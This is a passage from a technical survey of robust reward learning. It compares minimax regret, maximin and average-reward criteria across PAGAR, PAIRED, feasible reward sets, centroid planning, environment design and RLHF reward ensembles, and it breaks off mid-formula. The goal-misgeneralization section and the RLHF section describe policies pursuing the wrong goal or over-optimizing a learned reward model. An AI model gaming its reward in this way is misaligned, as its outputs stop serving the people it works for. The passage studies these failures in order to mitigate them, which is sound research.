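Methods that infer a reward from demonstrations usually train the apprentice on the single reward that fits best. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, argue that this reward can miss the point of the task, and that an apprentice trained on it alone will then fail. Their method, whose name stands for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward, keeps every reward under which the demonstrator is within a tolerance d of optimal:

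$$\mathcal{R}_d=\bigl\{r:\;V^*(r)-V(\pi_E,r)\le d\bigr\}.$$

It then trains one policy to minimize its largest regret over this set. Huang and colleagues defined their reward set the same way but used linear rewards and absolute maximin.

The bound for near-optimal demonstrators implies that it makes little difference whether the apprentice minimizes its largest regret or maximizes its worst-case margin when d is small. In that case, PAGAR differs from GAIL in practice mostly in how it searches for rewards.

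### Two policies and one reward

Regan and Boutilier's mixed-integer search for the best achievable return would be hopeless with a neural network. PAGAR instead trains a second policy, the antagonist or rival, to do as well as possible under the current reward. Its return stands in for the best achievable one. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the following steps:

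1. Run both policies in the environment.
2. Update the rival to increase its return under the current reward.
3. Update the apprentice to increase its own return under the same reward, using the rival's runs as well as its own.
4. Update the reward to widen the rival's lead over the apprentice, with a penalty if the demonstrations no longer fit the reward well enough.
5. Where the tolerance is enforced adaptively, raise the penalty if the reward is outside the set and lower it if the reward is inside.

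Subtracting one estimated return from the other gave very noisy results, so Zhou and Li use two approximations to the difference, each of which needs runs from only one policy. Both approximations assume that the rival is already optimal, and their error bounds grow with 1/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, if the two policies' action probabilities differ by 1% in some state, one of the bounds allows an error of almost 200 times the largest advantage of any single action. The approximations are therefore reliable only when the two policies are very similar.

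The idea of a second policy comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020). In its method, PAIRED, the reward is known and the adversary designs the environment, for example by placing the walls of a maze. An adversary that minimizes the apprentice's return can simply wall off the goal, which teaches the apprentice nothing. An adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by doing this, because the rival can't reach the goal either and the difference in returns is zero. It has to find mazes that the rival can solve and the apprentice can't.

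If the rival earns less than the best possible return, the estimated regret is too low. Suppose that under reward A the best return is 10, the rival gets 5 and the apprentice gets 4. Under reward B, the best return is 6, the rival gets 6 and the apprentice gets 3. The true regrets are 6 and 3, but the estimates are 1 and 3, so the adversary trains the apprentice on B. A small estimated regret may therefore mean only that the rival is weak. In PAGAR, the rival must also adapt to a reward that changes every round.

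PAIRED reduces the problem by comparing the rival's best run with the apprentice's average run. But when outcomes depend on chance, the rival's best run can exceed what any policy would achieve on average, so the regret estimate can also be too high.

### How much tolerance to allow

Zhou and Li give a small example in which the best-fitting reward is wrong. An agent has to visit each of two places, A and B, with a probability of at least 50%. One action always leads to B and never to A. The other leads to A, from which the agent reaches B about 25% of the time. The agent succeeds if it takes the second action with a probability between 50% and about 66%.

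Each candidate reward divides one unit of value between A and B. The one that fits the demonstrations best gives the whole unit to A, so an apprentice trained on it always goes to A and fails. Zhou and Li score each reward by its fit, and the best score is about 2.8. PAGAR also always goes to A when the cutoff is close to 2.8, but it succeeds with any cutoff below 1.1.

A short calculation shows why a wider set helps. Let p be the probability of going to A. Without discounting, and counting repeat visits, the regret is about 1.25(1 − p) if only A has value and 0.75p if only B does. The two are equal at p = 0.62, which is well within the range for success. Absolute maximin over the same rewards would choose p = 0.5, which is at the very edge of that range.

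If the tolerance is as tight as possible, only the best-fitting rewards remain. Zhou and Li prove that PAGAR then gives the same policy as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, provided the latter reaches an equilibrium. If the tolerance is too loose, the set can contain both a reward and its opposite, and no policy does well under both. The example avoids this problem because its rewards can only divide positive value between two places, but rewards represented by a neural network aren't restricted in this way.

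Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small tolerance and adjusting it according to how well the learned policy performs. But this requires someone to judge whether the policy succeeded, information the demonstrations alone don't provide.

### When the policy is guaranteed to be acceptable

Zhou and Li call a reward aligned with the task if a high enough return under it guarantees success and a low enough return guarantees failure. In the 2023 version, they prove that the apprentice stays out of the failure range of every aligned reward in the set under three conditions:

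- The set contains at least one aligned reward.
- Under the aligned rewards, the success range and the failure range are both narrow compared with the gap between them.
- Some policy succeeds under every aligned reward, and its regret under the misaligned rewards is smaller than that gap.

To guarantee success, they also require a policy whose regret under every reward in the set is smaller than the narrowest success range.

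For example, suppose that under every aligned reward, successful policies return between 9 and the optimum of 10, and failing policies return between 0 and 1. A failing policy then has a regret of at least 9. If some policy has a maximum regret below 8, the apprentice's policy, which minimizes maximum regret, also stays below 8 and can't fail. If some policy has a maximum regret below 1, the apprentice's return is above 9 and it succeeds. Dennis and colleagues had proved a similar result for PAIRED, with environments in place of rewards.

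These conditions suit tasks where success and failure are clearly separated, as Zhou and Li acknowledge, but partial success can make the separation less clear. Suppose that the reward is 1 for reaching a target and the task is to reach it at least 90% of the time. A policy that reaches it 89% of the time fails with a return of 0.89, so there is no gap between the returns of failing and successful policies. The designer can create one by defining the failure range as 0 to 0.4 and leaving returns between 0.4 and 0.9 unclassified, but the first guarantee then only rules out policies that reach the target at most 40% of the time. The 2024 version replaces success and failure with a ranking of policies and guarantees an acceptable one. In this example, though, that guarantee requires a policy whose regret is below 0.1 under every misaligned reward.

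The guarantees also need rewards with a fixed scale. If the network can multiply a reward by any positive number, it can shrink an aligned reward until the gap between success and failure is almost zero and the second condition fails. The shrunken reward remains in the set because the demonstrator's regret shrinks too. The entropy term in the practical algorithms helps prevent this, because a reward close to zero predicts nearly random behaviour and fits the demonstrations badly. But in the 2024 version, the theorems that refer to demonstrations omit that term.

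Zhou and Li think it reasonable to assume that the demonstrator has low regret under every reward in the set. But if its regret is low enough for the success guarantee, the demonstrator succeeds at the task, and so would an exact copy of it. The theorems therefore give PAGAR an advantage over an apprentice that has learned the wrong reward, but not over one that can copy the demonstrator perfectly. PAGAR is more likely to be useful when there are too few demonstrations to copy the demonstrator accurately or when the apprentice works in a different environment.

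However, the theorem's conditions are harder to meet with few demonstrations. The 2024 version requires some policy to produce runs close to the demonstrations, especially if the reward can change sharply between similar runs. When a maze has a new layout every time, no policy's runs will all resemble a single demonstration. A good result from one demonstration would be encouraging, but the theorem would probably not explain it.

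### Mazes and simulated robots

Zhou and Li tested PAGAR on two kinds of maze. In one, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a target. In the other, it has to find an opening in a wall. The layout changes in every episode, and the agent sees only a small area in front of it. They compared PAGAR with GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn. VAIL limits how much information GAIL's classifier can use, and IQ-Learn doesn't learn a separate reward.

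With 10 demonstrations, PAGAR needed fewer practice steps than the other methods to learn good policies. With one demonstration, it learned much faster than VAIL, the only method it was compared with. Zhou and Li then took 10 demonstrations from the maze with one wall and had the apprentices practise in three other mazes, two with more walls and one with four rooms. PAGAR did better than all three alternatives. Zhou and Li report the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

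These results are the best evidence for PAGAR, because Zhou and Li set an actual tolerance in the mazes and the tasks have a clear success condition. But PAGAR also has a second policy whose runs help train the apprentice. A version with the second policy but only the best-fitting reward would show how much of the gain comes from minimizing regret.

In simulated robot control, PAGAR usually reached the same performance as the methods it built on, but in fewer iterations. On one task it needed half as many as GAIL and VAIL. But PAGAR runs two policies in each iteration, so halving the iterations saves no runs if both policies collect a full batch of experience. Most of these experiments used the tightest tolerance, at which PAGAR in theory has the same solution as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, so the speed is hard to attribute to a wider reward set.

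In another experiment, Zhou and Li used only recorded data. They combined PAGAR with RECOIL, an imitation method for such data, and averaged the scores over four random seeds. In the last column, the reported spreads are assumed to be standard deviations.

| Task | RECOIL | PAGAR with RECOIL | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 | 4.29 | 1.4 |
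| Halfcheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 | 12.10 | 8.8 |
| Walker2d | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 | 7.66 | 3.2 |

The largest gain, on halfcheetah, is the least certain, since one bad run of RECOIL could account for most of it. The gains on hopper and ant are more convincing, though four seeds are very few.

It is also doubtful whether this experiment tests minimax regret. Zhou and Li used a heuristic in place of regret, gave it a fixed weight and stated no tolerance. The heuristic has one term for the demonstrations and one for the other recorded data. As printed, the second term multiplies the reward by the smaller of zero and a ratio of probabilities. The ratio can't be negative, so this term is always zero. Adding a constant to the reward also changes the heuristic, but in a true regret the constant would cancel.

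None of Zhou and Li's experiments applies absolute maximin to the same reward set, so they don't show which criterion works better. A comparison would need to limit reward offsets, because in fixed-length tasks an adversary that minimizes return could otherwise keep lowering the offset without giving the apprentice anything to learn from.

### Worst cases over training environments

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies PAIRED's approach to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In its example, a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner instead. The worst case here is over training environments, not rewards, because the training program always rewards the correct goal,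 which is reaching the cheese.

A mouse that always goes to the corner loses very little average return if the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of the mazes. Its regret in those mazes is high, though, so an adversary that maximizes regret will keep choosing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret is also within ε of the best average return for any mix of the available mazes. The proof assumes the policy observes the whole maze, so that a single policy can be optimal in every one.

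In their experiments, the mouse learned the wrong goal when trained on a fixed mix of mazes, unless the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of them. All the regret-based methods worked when this was true of only 1% of mazes, and some worked with even fewer.

They also tested how much the regret estimate matters. One estimate treated the highest return achieved in a maze as the best possible, while the other used the true best return, calculated with a path-finding program. In a harder task with keys and chests, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used the first estimate. The agent rarely achieved a high return by chance in the important mazes, so the estimated regret for those mazes was small. With the exact calculation, the same adversary worked well at every nonzero share of such mazes they tested. PAGAR's rival could cause the same kind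 of error, but Zhou and Li had no exact calculation to check it against.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also compared minimax regret with absolute maximin by modifying the same training methods so that the adversary chose mazes with the lowest return. The adversary soon filled the training set with mazes where the mouse earned nothing, including some where the cheese was out of reach. The resulting policies performed badly even in ordinary mazes. This is strong evidence against absolute maximin when some environments are impossible, but it doesn't settle which criterion is better when rewards are uncertain. The regret-based methods worked because the mouse received the correct reward in the rare mazes, whereas an apprentice with only demonstrations would have to infer that reward.

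## Carrying demonstrated behaviour into a new environment

An apprentice may have to work in an environment the demonstrator never faced, for example one where a door is locked, the motors respond differently or a rule forbids part of the building. Huang and colleagues' apprentice used a few known features to adapt to such a change, but all three criteria have problems when the reward can be any function of the state and action.

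### Every reward that explains the demonstrator

The feasible set contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal in the original environment. If V(π, r; p) is the return of π under reward r and transition probabilities p, the set is

$$\mathcal{R}_E=\Bigl\{r:\;V(\pi_E,r;p)=\max_{\pi}V(\pi,r;p)\Bigr\}.$$

Metelli and colleagues use an explicit formula for this set. When the apprentice knows the demonstrator's action in every state and the task never ends, the feasible rewards are exactly those of the form

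$$r(s,a)=U(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s')-A(s,a).$$

Here U can be any function of the state, and the demonstrations give no information about it. A(s, a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for all others.

The U terms are a form of the potential shaping that Skalse and colleagues catalogued. In the original environment they cancel on average, though not always within a single run if outcomes depend on chance, so they only add U(s₀) to every policy's return. If the transition probabilities change to p′, they contribute

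$$U(s_0)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{s'}\bigl(p'(s'\mid s_t,a_t)-p(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\bigr)U(s')\Bigr],$$

which depends on the policy. Suppose a door used to open on half of all attempts and now always opens. Let γ be 0.9, and let U be 10 for the room behind the door and 0 for the corridor. Each attempt at the door now gains 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. If U is −10 for the room, each attempt loses 4.5. Both rewards fit the demonstrations equally well, so an ambiguity that was harmless in the old building can determine the right choice in the new one.

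### Losing the demonstrator as a baseline

Demonstrator-relative maximin needs the demonstrator's return under p′. The apprentice can't compute that return if the demonstrator's policy would reach states the demonstrations never covered. Even a fully known policy can be a poor benchmark, because the demonstrator chose its actions for the old dynamics.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* illustrates this with a grid with reversed controls, where the command for "right" moves the agent left. An apprentice that repeated the demonstrator's commands, and acted at random in cells the demonstrator had not visited, behaved in a way that made little sense. A copied policy may also break a new constraint. The apprentice can then no longer choose that policy, and nothing guarantees a worst-case margin of at least zero.

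The apprentice could instead subtract the demonstrator's return in the old environment, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did with training totals, but this is too strict over the full feasible set. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the discount factor stays the same, the worst-case margin is finite only for a policy that visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the demonstrator did, because feasible rewards can penalize any difference without limit. The new dynamics may make an exact match impossible.

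### A complete tie under absolute maximin

Absolute maximin needs no baseline, but it fails completely here. Suppose each reward may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the range that Metelli and colleagues use, and the task never ends. The constant reward −1 makes every policy optimal, so it is feasible whatever the demonstrator did. In the new environment it gives every policy a return of −1/(1 − γ). No reward in the range can give a policy less than that, so

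$$\min_{r}V(\pi,r;p')=-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

All policies tie, including one that never moves. Neither the demonstrations nor the new dynamics influence the choice. Removing the constant reward from the set doesn't break the tie, because rewards arbitrarily close to it remain and the lower limit stays the same. In a task with a fixed length of H steps, all policies tie at −H.

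The tie requires that the reward is unconstrained in every state and that the demonstrator is optimal or within some tolerance of it. Huang and colleagues fixed the target's value at 10, which excluded constant rewards from their set. A model in which a noisy demonstrator takes better actions more often can also exclude them. Under a constant reward, that demonstrator would act randomly, so any clear preference in the demonstrations rules out a constant reward.

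If rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1, as Kim and colleagues require, policies do not automatically tie, but the constant reward still limits the worst case. With 400 cells and five actions, the constant reward is 1/2,000, or 0.0005, for every action in every cell, so no policy can have a worst-case average reward per step above that, however good the demonstrations are.

### Regret without limit

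The constant reward does not affect minimax regret, since every policy has zero regret under it. But regret grows with the scale of the reward, and the feasible set has no upper limit on scale.

An example in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows the consequence. An agent has three actions, all of which keep it in the same room, and the demonstrator always takes action 1. In the new environment, action 3 leads to a second room, where the agent stays. The demonstrator could not reach that room, so a feasible reward can assign any value to the second room. With γ = 0.9 and any positive k, the regrets under two feasible rewards are as follows.

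| Policy | Only the second room pays k per step | The second room and action 1 both pay k per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 9k | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 9k | 10k |
| Action 3 | 0 | k |

Each policy, and every mixture of them, has positive regret in at least one column. Since k can be arbitrarily large, every policy has infinite maximum regret. Minimax regret therefore also ends in a tie, though for a different reason.

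### Putting the rewards in a box

The usual fix is to keep only the feasible rewards whose entries all lie in a fixed range. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the range from 0 to 1 and choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret in the new environment. If there is a constraint, they measure regret against the best policy that obeys it. In a task of fixed length, a range from −1 to 1 would give the same policy, because shifting the rewards leaves regret unchanged and rescaling them doubles every regret.

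The method guarantees that if the true reward is in the set, the apprentice's true regret is at most the maximum regret it has computed. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable value of this maximum the "uninformativeness" of the feedback.

This turns the condition from Skalse and colleagues, that all feasible rewards should lead to the same outcome, into a matter of degree. Suppose action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0 under one reward, while A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 1 under another. The best action differs between the two rewards, so the condition fails, but choosing A never loses more than 0.1. For an example of this form, Lazzati and Metelli recommend an even mixture of the two actions. That can't be right, since the even mixture has a regret of 0.5 under the first reward. The minimax regret mixture takes A with probability 91% and has a maximum regret of 0.09.

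Eight months later, the same two researchers raised three objections to their own method. One is that nobody can explain what bias the box, the designer's bounds on the rewards, introduces. In the example with two rooms, suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Always taking action 1 has regret of up to 18, and always taking action 3 has regret of up to 20. The best randomization takes action 3 with probability 47% and has a maximum regret of about 9.5. If the designer allows the second room to be as bad as −3, that probability falls to 32%. The designer's bounds alone cause this change, because the demonstrations contain no information about the second room.

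The other objections are that the method may be too cautious and that its optimization is hard. The adversary maximizes a convex function, as in Regan and Boutilier's search problem. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the easier problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another, but it does not give one for planning.

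In the test of Rob-ReL, an agent drives along a three-lane road and passes a ball, squares and triangles. It doesn't know how much a person values each of these objects. From one set of demonstrations, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of individual runs, it has to estimate how much the person prefers always steering right to always steering left. Over the feasible rewards, the difference in return ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. The true difference is 0.39.

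The same two limits would be enough to choose between the policies by minimax regret. Steering right has a maximum regret of 0.62, and steering left has a maximum regret of 1.02. A mixture that puts 62% weight on steering right has a maximum regret of 0.39. The guarantee is correct but weak, because six pieces of feedback did not even establish which policy is better.

### Planning with the average reward

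*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* proposes minimizing average regret over a bounded set of feasible rewards. The best achievable return under each reward doesn't depend on the apprentice's choice, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average return. The apprentice can do this by computing the average reward in the set, called the centroid, and solving one ordinary planning problem with it, subject to any new constraints.

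The average depends on which bounded set the designer uses, and the box favours some policies over others. Suppose an agent can stay in one state forever or move permanently to a second state, which has two actions. If rewards are drawn uniformly from the box and γ is close to 1, moving is optimal in two thirds of draws, because the second state offers two chances of a high reward. Each of the two policies that stay is optimal in a sixth of draws, and each of the two that move is optimal in a third. With a set that lacked this bias, each of the four policies would be optimal in a quarter of draws.

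Lazzati and Metelli instead bound U and A. They scale the bound on U so that the feasible set of every deterministic policy has the same volume. With these bounds, the average is easy to find. U is as likely to be positive as negative, so the terms that caused trouble in new environments average to zero. A is zero for demonstrated actions and averages half its upper bound for the others. After the addition of a constant and a change of scale, the centroid is

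$$\bar r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the demonstrator visits } s \text{ and takes } a,\\ 0 & \text{if it visits } s \text{ and takes another action},\\ 1/|\mathcal A| & \text{if it never visits } s,\end{cases}$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions.

The last value averages over all the actions the demonstrator might have taken in that state. Equal volumes matter only for this value, because they give each possible action the same weight. In a visited state, the demonstrated action is known, and the volume only rescales the average.

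The centroid takes little computation to find. The apprentice can fill in the table from recordings without knowing the old transition probabilities, and the table is exact once the recordings include every state the demonstrator visits. If the demonstrator was optimal, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward.

The word "unbiased" overstates the case for this set. Lazzati and Metelli prove that its volumes can be unequal in a new environment, where the apprentice has to act. They also show that the ordinary box favours no deterministic policy on average when the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random. They present their set as a mathematical device and do not assume that real rewards follow its distribution.

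If the demonstrator randomizes to keep its options open, as in the maximum-entropy model, the centroid reward for each action is the logarithm of that action's probability. An action taken 80% of the time gets a reward of −0.22, and one taken 20% of the time gets −1.61. In the simulations, every action in an unvisited state got about −14, the logarithm of one in a million. This apprentice therefore quickly returns to familiar states, whereas the version for an optimal demonstrator gives unfamiliar states a middling reward. The designer's default determines what the apprentice does where it has no evidence, as with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reference points.

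### Replaying commands under reversed controls

The simulations use 10-by-10 grids with commands for the four directions and for staying put. In the new environment the directions are reversed, and in some runs certain cells are forbidden. Lazzati and Metelli compared the centroid policy with a mimic, the policy whose visits and actions in the new environment are as close as possible to the demonstrator's in the old one.

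The mimic and the centroid policy both tried to return to cells the demonstrator had visited and repeat its commands there. The mimic preferred the cells where the demonstrator had spent most time, while the centroid policy treated all visited cells alike. When an obstacle blocked the way and γ was 0.9, the mimic went around it, but the centroid policy went to visited cells on the near side. With γ = 0.99, the centroid policy also went around. Planning with one arbitrarily chosen feasible reward produced behaviour that was largely unrelated to the demonstrator's.

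These results show what the method does, but not whether it serves the demonstrator's purpose. Lazzati and Metelli did not score the policies under a true reward or compare them with minimax regret.

For example, a parcel robot starts at the left end of a corridor, against a wall. The demonstrator presses "right" three times, reaches the delivery point and stays there. If the controls are then reversed, pressing "right" pushes the robot into the wall and leaves it in its starting cell. The centroid assigns a reward of 1 to pressing "right" in that cell, the highest reward available. Pushing against the wall forever is therefore optimal under the centroid, even though the robot never delivers the parcel.

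This failure occurs because the set of rewards allows a command to be valuable in itself. If rewards depended only on the robot's location, the robot could press "left" three times and pass through the same cells in the same order. That route would be optimal under every feasible reward, so its maximum regret would be zero.

However, Metelli and colleagues show that restricting the rewards in this way can make the feasible set very sensitive to errors in the estimated dynamics. Suppose the demonstrator chooses an action that leads to room A 51% of the time and room B 49% of the time, although another action leads to each room half the time. The demonstrator appears to prefer A. If the apprentice estimates the chance of reaching A as 49% instead of 51%, it will conclude that the demonstrator prefers B. When rewards can depend on actions, small errors of this kind change the set only slightly.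 Requiring demonstrated actions to be better than the others by a fixed margin would exclude constant rewards, but it would create the same sensitivity.

Averaging can still be more sensible than guarding against the worst case. In the example with two rooms, the centroid gives action 1 a return of 10 and action 3 a return of 3, so the apprentice copies the demonstrator. The apprentice's maximum regret within the box is then 18, almost twice the 9.5 of the minimax regret mixture. But an apprentice following that mixture enters an unknown room almost half the time, giving up an action the demonstrator is known to favour. If the room is as likely to be bad as good, staying is better on average. The lower maximum regret is a good reason to enter only if the designer can justify the box's bounds and considers a large missed opportunity as serious as an equally large loss.

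### More demonstrators and other environments

More evidence can reduce the need for these compromises. Kim and colleagues show that a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the feasible set if its declared bound on suboptimality is smaller than the share of discounted time it spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already seen. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and the new one spends 30% of its discounted time on others, a bound below 0.003 is enough. A demonstrator with a looser bound may also shrink the set, but this condition doesn't guarantee it.

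Progress can be measured by the maximum regret of the truly optimal policy over the remaining rewards. This regret is guaranteed to be small if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their bounds are tight. In a version of the portal experiment where each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, the optimal policy's regret under the selected reward fell from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with twenty. With the maximum-entropy baseline, it fell from 0.594 to 0.330.

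All of this took place in the original environment. If a policy's maximum regret reaches zero there, that policy is optimal under every remaining reward, just as if the apprentice had watched an optimal demonstrator. But the U terms are still free, so the apprentice may not know what to do once the dynamics change.

Demonstrations in a second environment provide information that more demonstrations in the first cannot, because U terms that cancel under one set of transition probabilities generally don't cancel under another. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) cite earlier proofs that, under certain conditions, demonstrations under different dynamics can identify the reward up to a constant. They then ask which environment the demonstrator should work in next.

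Their learner keeps a posterior over rewards. For each candidate environment T, it finds the policy with the smallest average regret, then chooses the environment where even this policy does worst. As with the centroid, the policy with the smallest average regret is the best one for the average reward R̄, so the learner looks for the environment that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\Bigl[\max_{\pi}V(\pi,R;T)\Bigr]-\max_{\pi}V(\pi,\bar R;T).$$

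Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel to the correct room, which is equally likely to be the kitchen or the laboratory, and it can visit only one of them. If both doors are open, a robot that knew the destination would earn 10, but one that doesn't can expect only 5, so the average regret is 5. If the laboratory is locked, going to the kitchen is the best policy under both rewards, so the regret is zero. The learner therefore asks for a demonstration with both doors open. Like PAIRED's adversary, it has no reason to choose an environment in which no policy can earn any reward, because the regret there is also zero.

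In one maze used by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the demonstrator avoids lava and walks to the nearest of three goal squares. Repeated demonstrations in the same maze would reveal only that goal. The learner instead chose three mazes in turn, and located all three goals and most of the lava. The researchers also tested the learned rewards under unfamiliar dynamics, in continuous mazes and simulated robots, and report that they performed better than those learned by several other methods.

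They prove that when the quantity above is zero for every candidate environment, planning with the average reward is optimal in all of them under every reward still possible under the posterior. The apprentice then needs neither a worst case nor a demonstrator baseline. But the proof covers only the candidate environments, and it requires the true reward to be among those still possible. If the apprentice will work in a single known building and the demonstrator can go there, demonstrating in that building is more direct. Choosing environments is more useful when the apprentice must work in many buildings and the demonstrator has time for only a few.

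## Language models trained on uncertain rewards

Developers often train a language model to imitate demonstrations of good responses, then train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a reward model to these comparisons, and train the language model to earn a high reward. The language model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The reward model is only an estimate of what people want, so developers face the same choice among worst-case return, margin and regret.

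### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is

$$P(y_2\succ y_1\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Training adjusts the reward function to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

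Only differences in reward appear in the formula. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x fits the comparisons equally well. The comparisons therefore can't determine the constant for each prompt. They do determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward would predict more consistent choices. With a single reward model, the undetermined constants are harmless, because the language model can't choose its prompts.

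### Optimizing the learned reward too far

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a stronger reward model stood in for true quality. During training, the learned reward kept rising, while the stronger model's reward rose and then fell. This pattern, called over-optimization, occurs because the reward model has learned from a limited set of responses, and training moves the language model towards responses unlike them, especially those that the reward model scores too highly.

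Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models disagree about such responses. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models predicted people's choices 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their highest-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Training a language model against one of the reward models increased the disagreement.

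In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) found similar variation on a simple factual question. Ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman.

The usual safeguard is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the initial model. The penalty limits the damage from errors in the reward model but does not correct them. It also discourages real improvements.

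### The worst case over several reward models

A developer can train several reward models and give each response the lowest of their scores. The models' free offsets can then determine which response wins. Suppose model A scores a short answer 4 and a long answer 1, while model B scores them 2 and 3. The lowest scores are 2 and 1, so the short answer wins. If B's offset for this prompt is lower by 5, its scores become −3 and −2, and the long answer wins. The short answer's average score is higher by 1 in both cases.

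Eisenstein and colleagues call minimums and medians across reward models meaningless when the models' offsets can take any value. They therefore add a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each compared pair. This pulls the pair's average reward towards zero, so the average serves as a reference point. In the example, subtracting each model's own average gives scores of 1.5 and −1.5 for model A and −0.5 and 0.5 for model B. The lowest scores for the two responses are then −0.5 and −1.5, whatever the original offsets were.

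Even with this correction, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse than the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation. Ensembles of five reward models did better than single models, especially when the members had different pretraining seeds.

No way of combining the scores removed errors that every model in the ensemble shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats. Optimizing for the worst case over the ensemble can't guard against these errors because no model in it penalizes them.

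### Subtracting a reference policy's reward

Another way to remove the offset is to subtract the reward of a fixed reference before taking the worst case. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, do this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They fit the weights to the comparisons, put an ellipsoid of plausible weights around the estimate, and choose the policy that maximizes

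$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\theta\cdot\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\varphi(x,y)]-v\bigr).$$

Here φ(x, y) is the response's feature vector, the expectation averages over prompts and the policy's responses, and v is a reference vector.

Their example has one prompt and two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The responses differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first, which acts as an offset. Without a reference, the uncertainty penalty on the response (1, 1) grows without limit as the regularization of the estimate goes to zero. With the reference v = (1, 0), this penalty is at most the radius of the ellipsoid.

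Subtracting v can change the worst-case choice. With a regularization constant of 0.01, the penalties without a reference are 10.05 and 10.00 times the radius, so they almost cancel when the apprentice compares the two responses. With v = (1, 0), the penalties are about 1 and 0 times the radius, so the apprentice chooses the other response over the reference only if its estimated advantage exceeds about one radius. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

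They also prove that caution can be necessary. In a problem with four actions, the policy that maximizes the best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The cautious policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues extend the approach to general reward functions, including neural networks. Their reward set contains every function that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. They then apply demonstrator-relative maximin, with a reference policy in place of the demonstrator. They include the reference policy because comparisons limit the uncertainty about differences in reward between responses, but not about the reward of any single response.

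The chosen policy does at least as well as the reference if the true reward is in the set and the apprentice could copy the reference, as in Petrik and colleagues' safe policy improvement. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the policy that generated one side of the comparisons as the reference, so that the chosen policy is at least as good as that part of the data.

The apprentice can also approach a better target policy if the comparisons cover what that policy does. When people judge whole sequences of actions, the data must cover whole sequences, and Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of the individual steps is not enough. If the target is at most twice as likely as the data-generating policy to take any given action at each step, it can still be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to produce a particular ten-step sequence. They also note that the exact optimization is computationally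 hard in general, so a practical version replaces the limit on the reward set with a penalty.

Banerjee and colleagues arrive at a similar rule by a different route. They penalize departures from the initial policy π₀ more heavily for responses whose reward estimates have a high variance. If R̂ lists the estimated rewards and Σ their variances, they maximize

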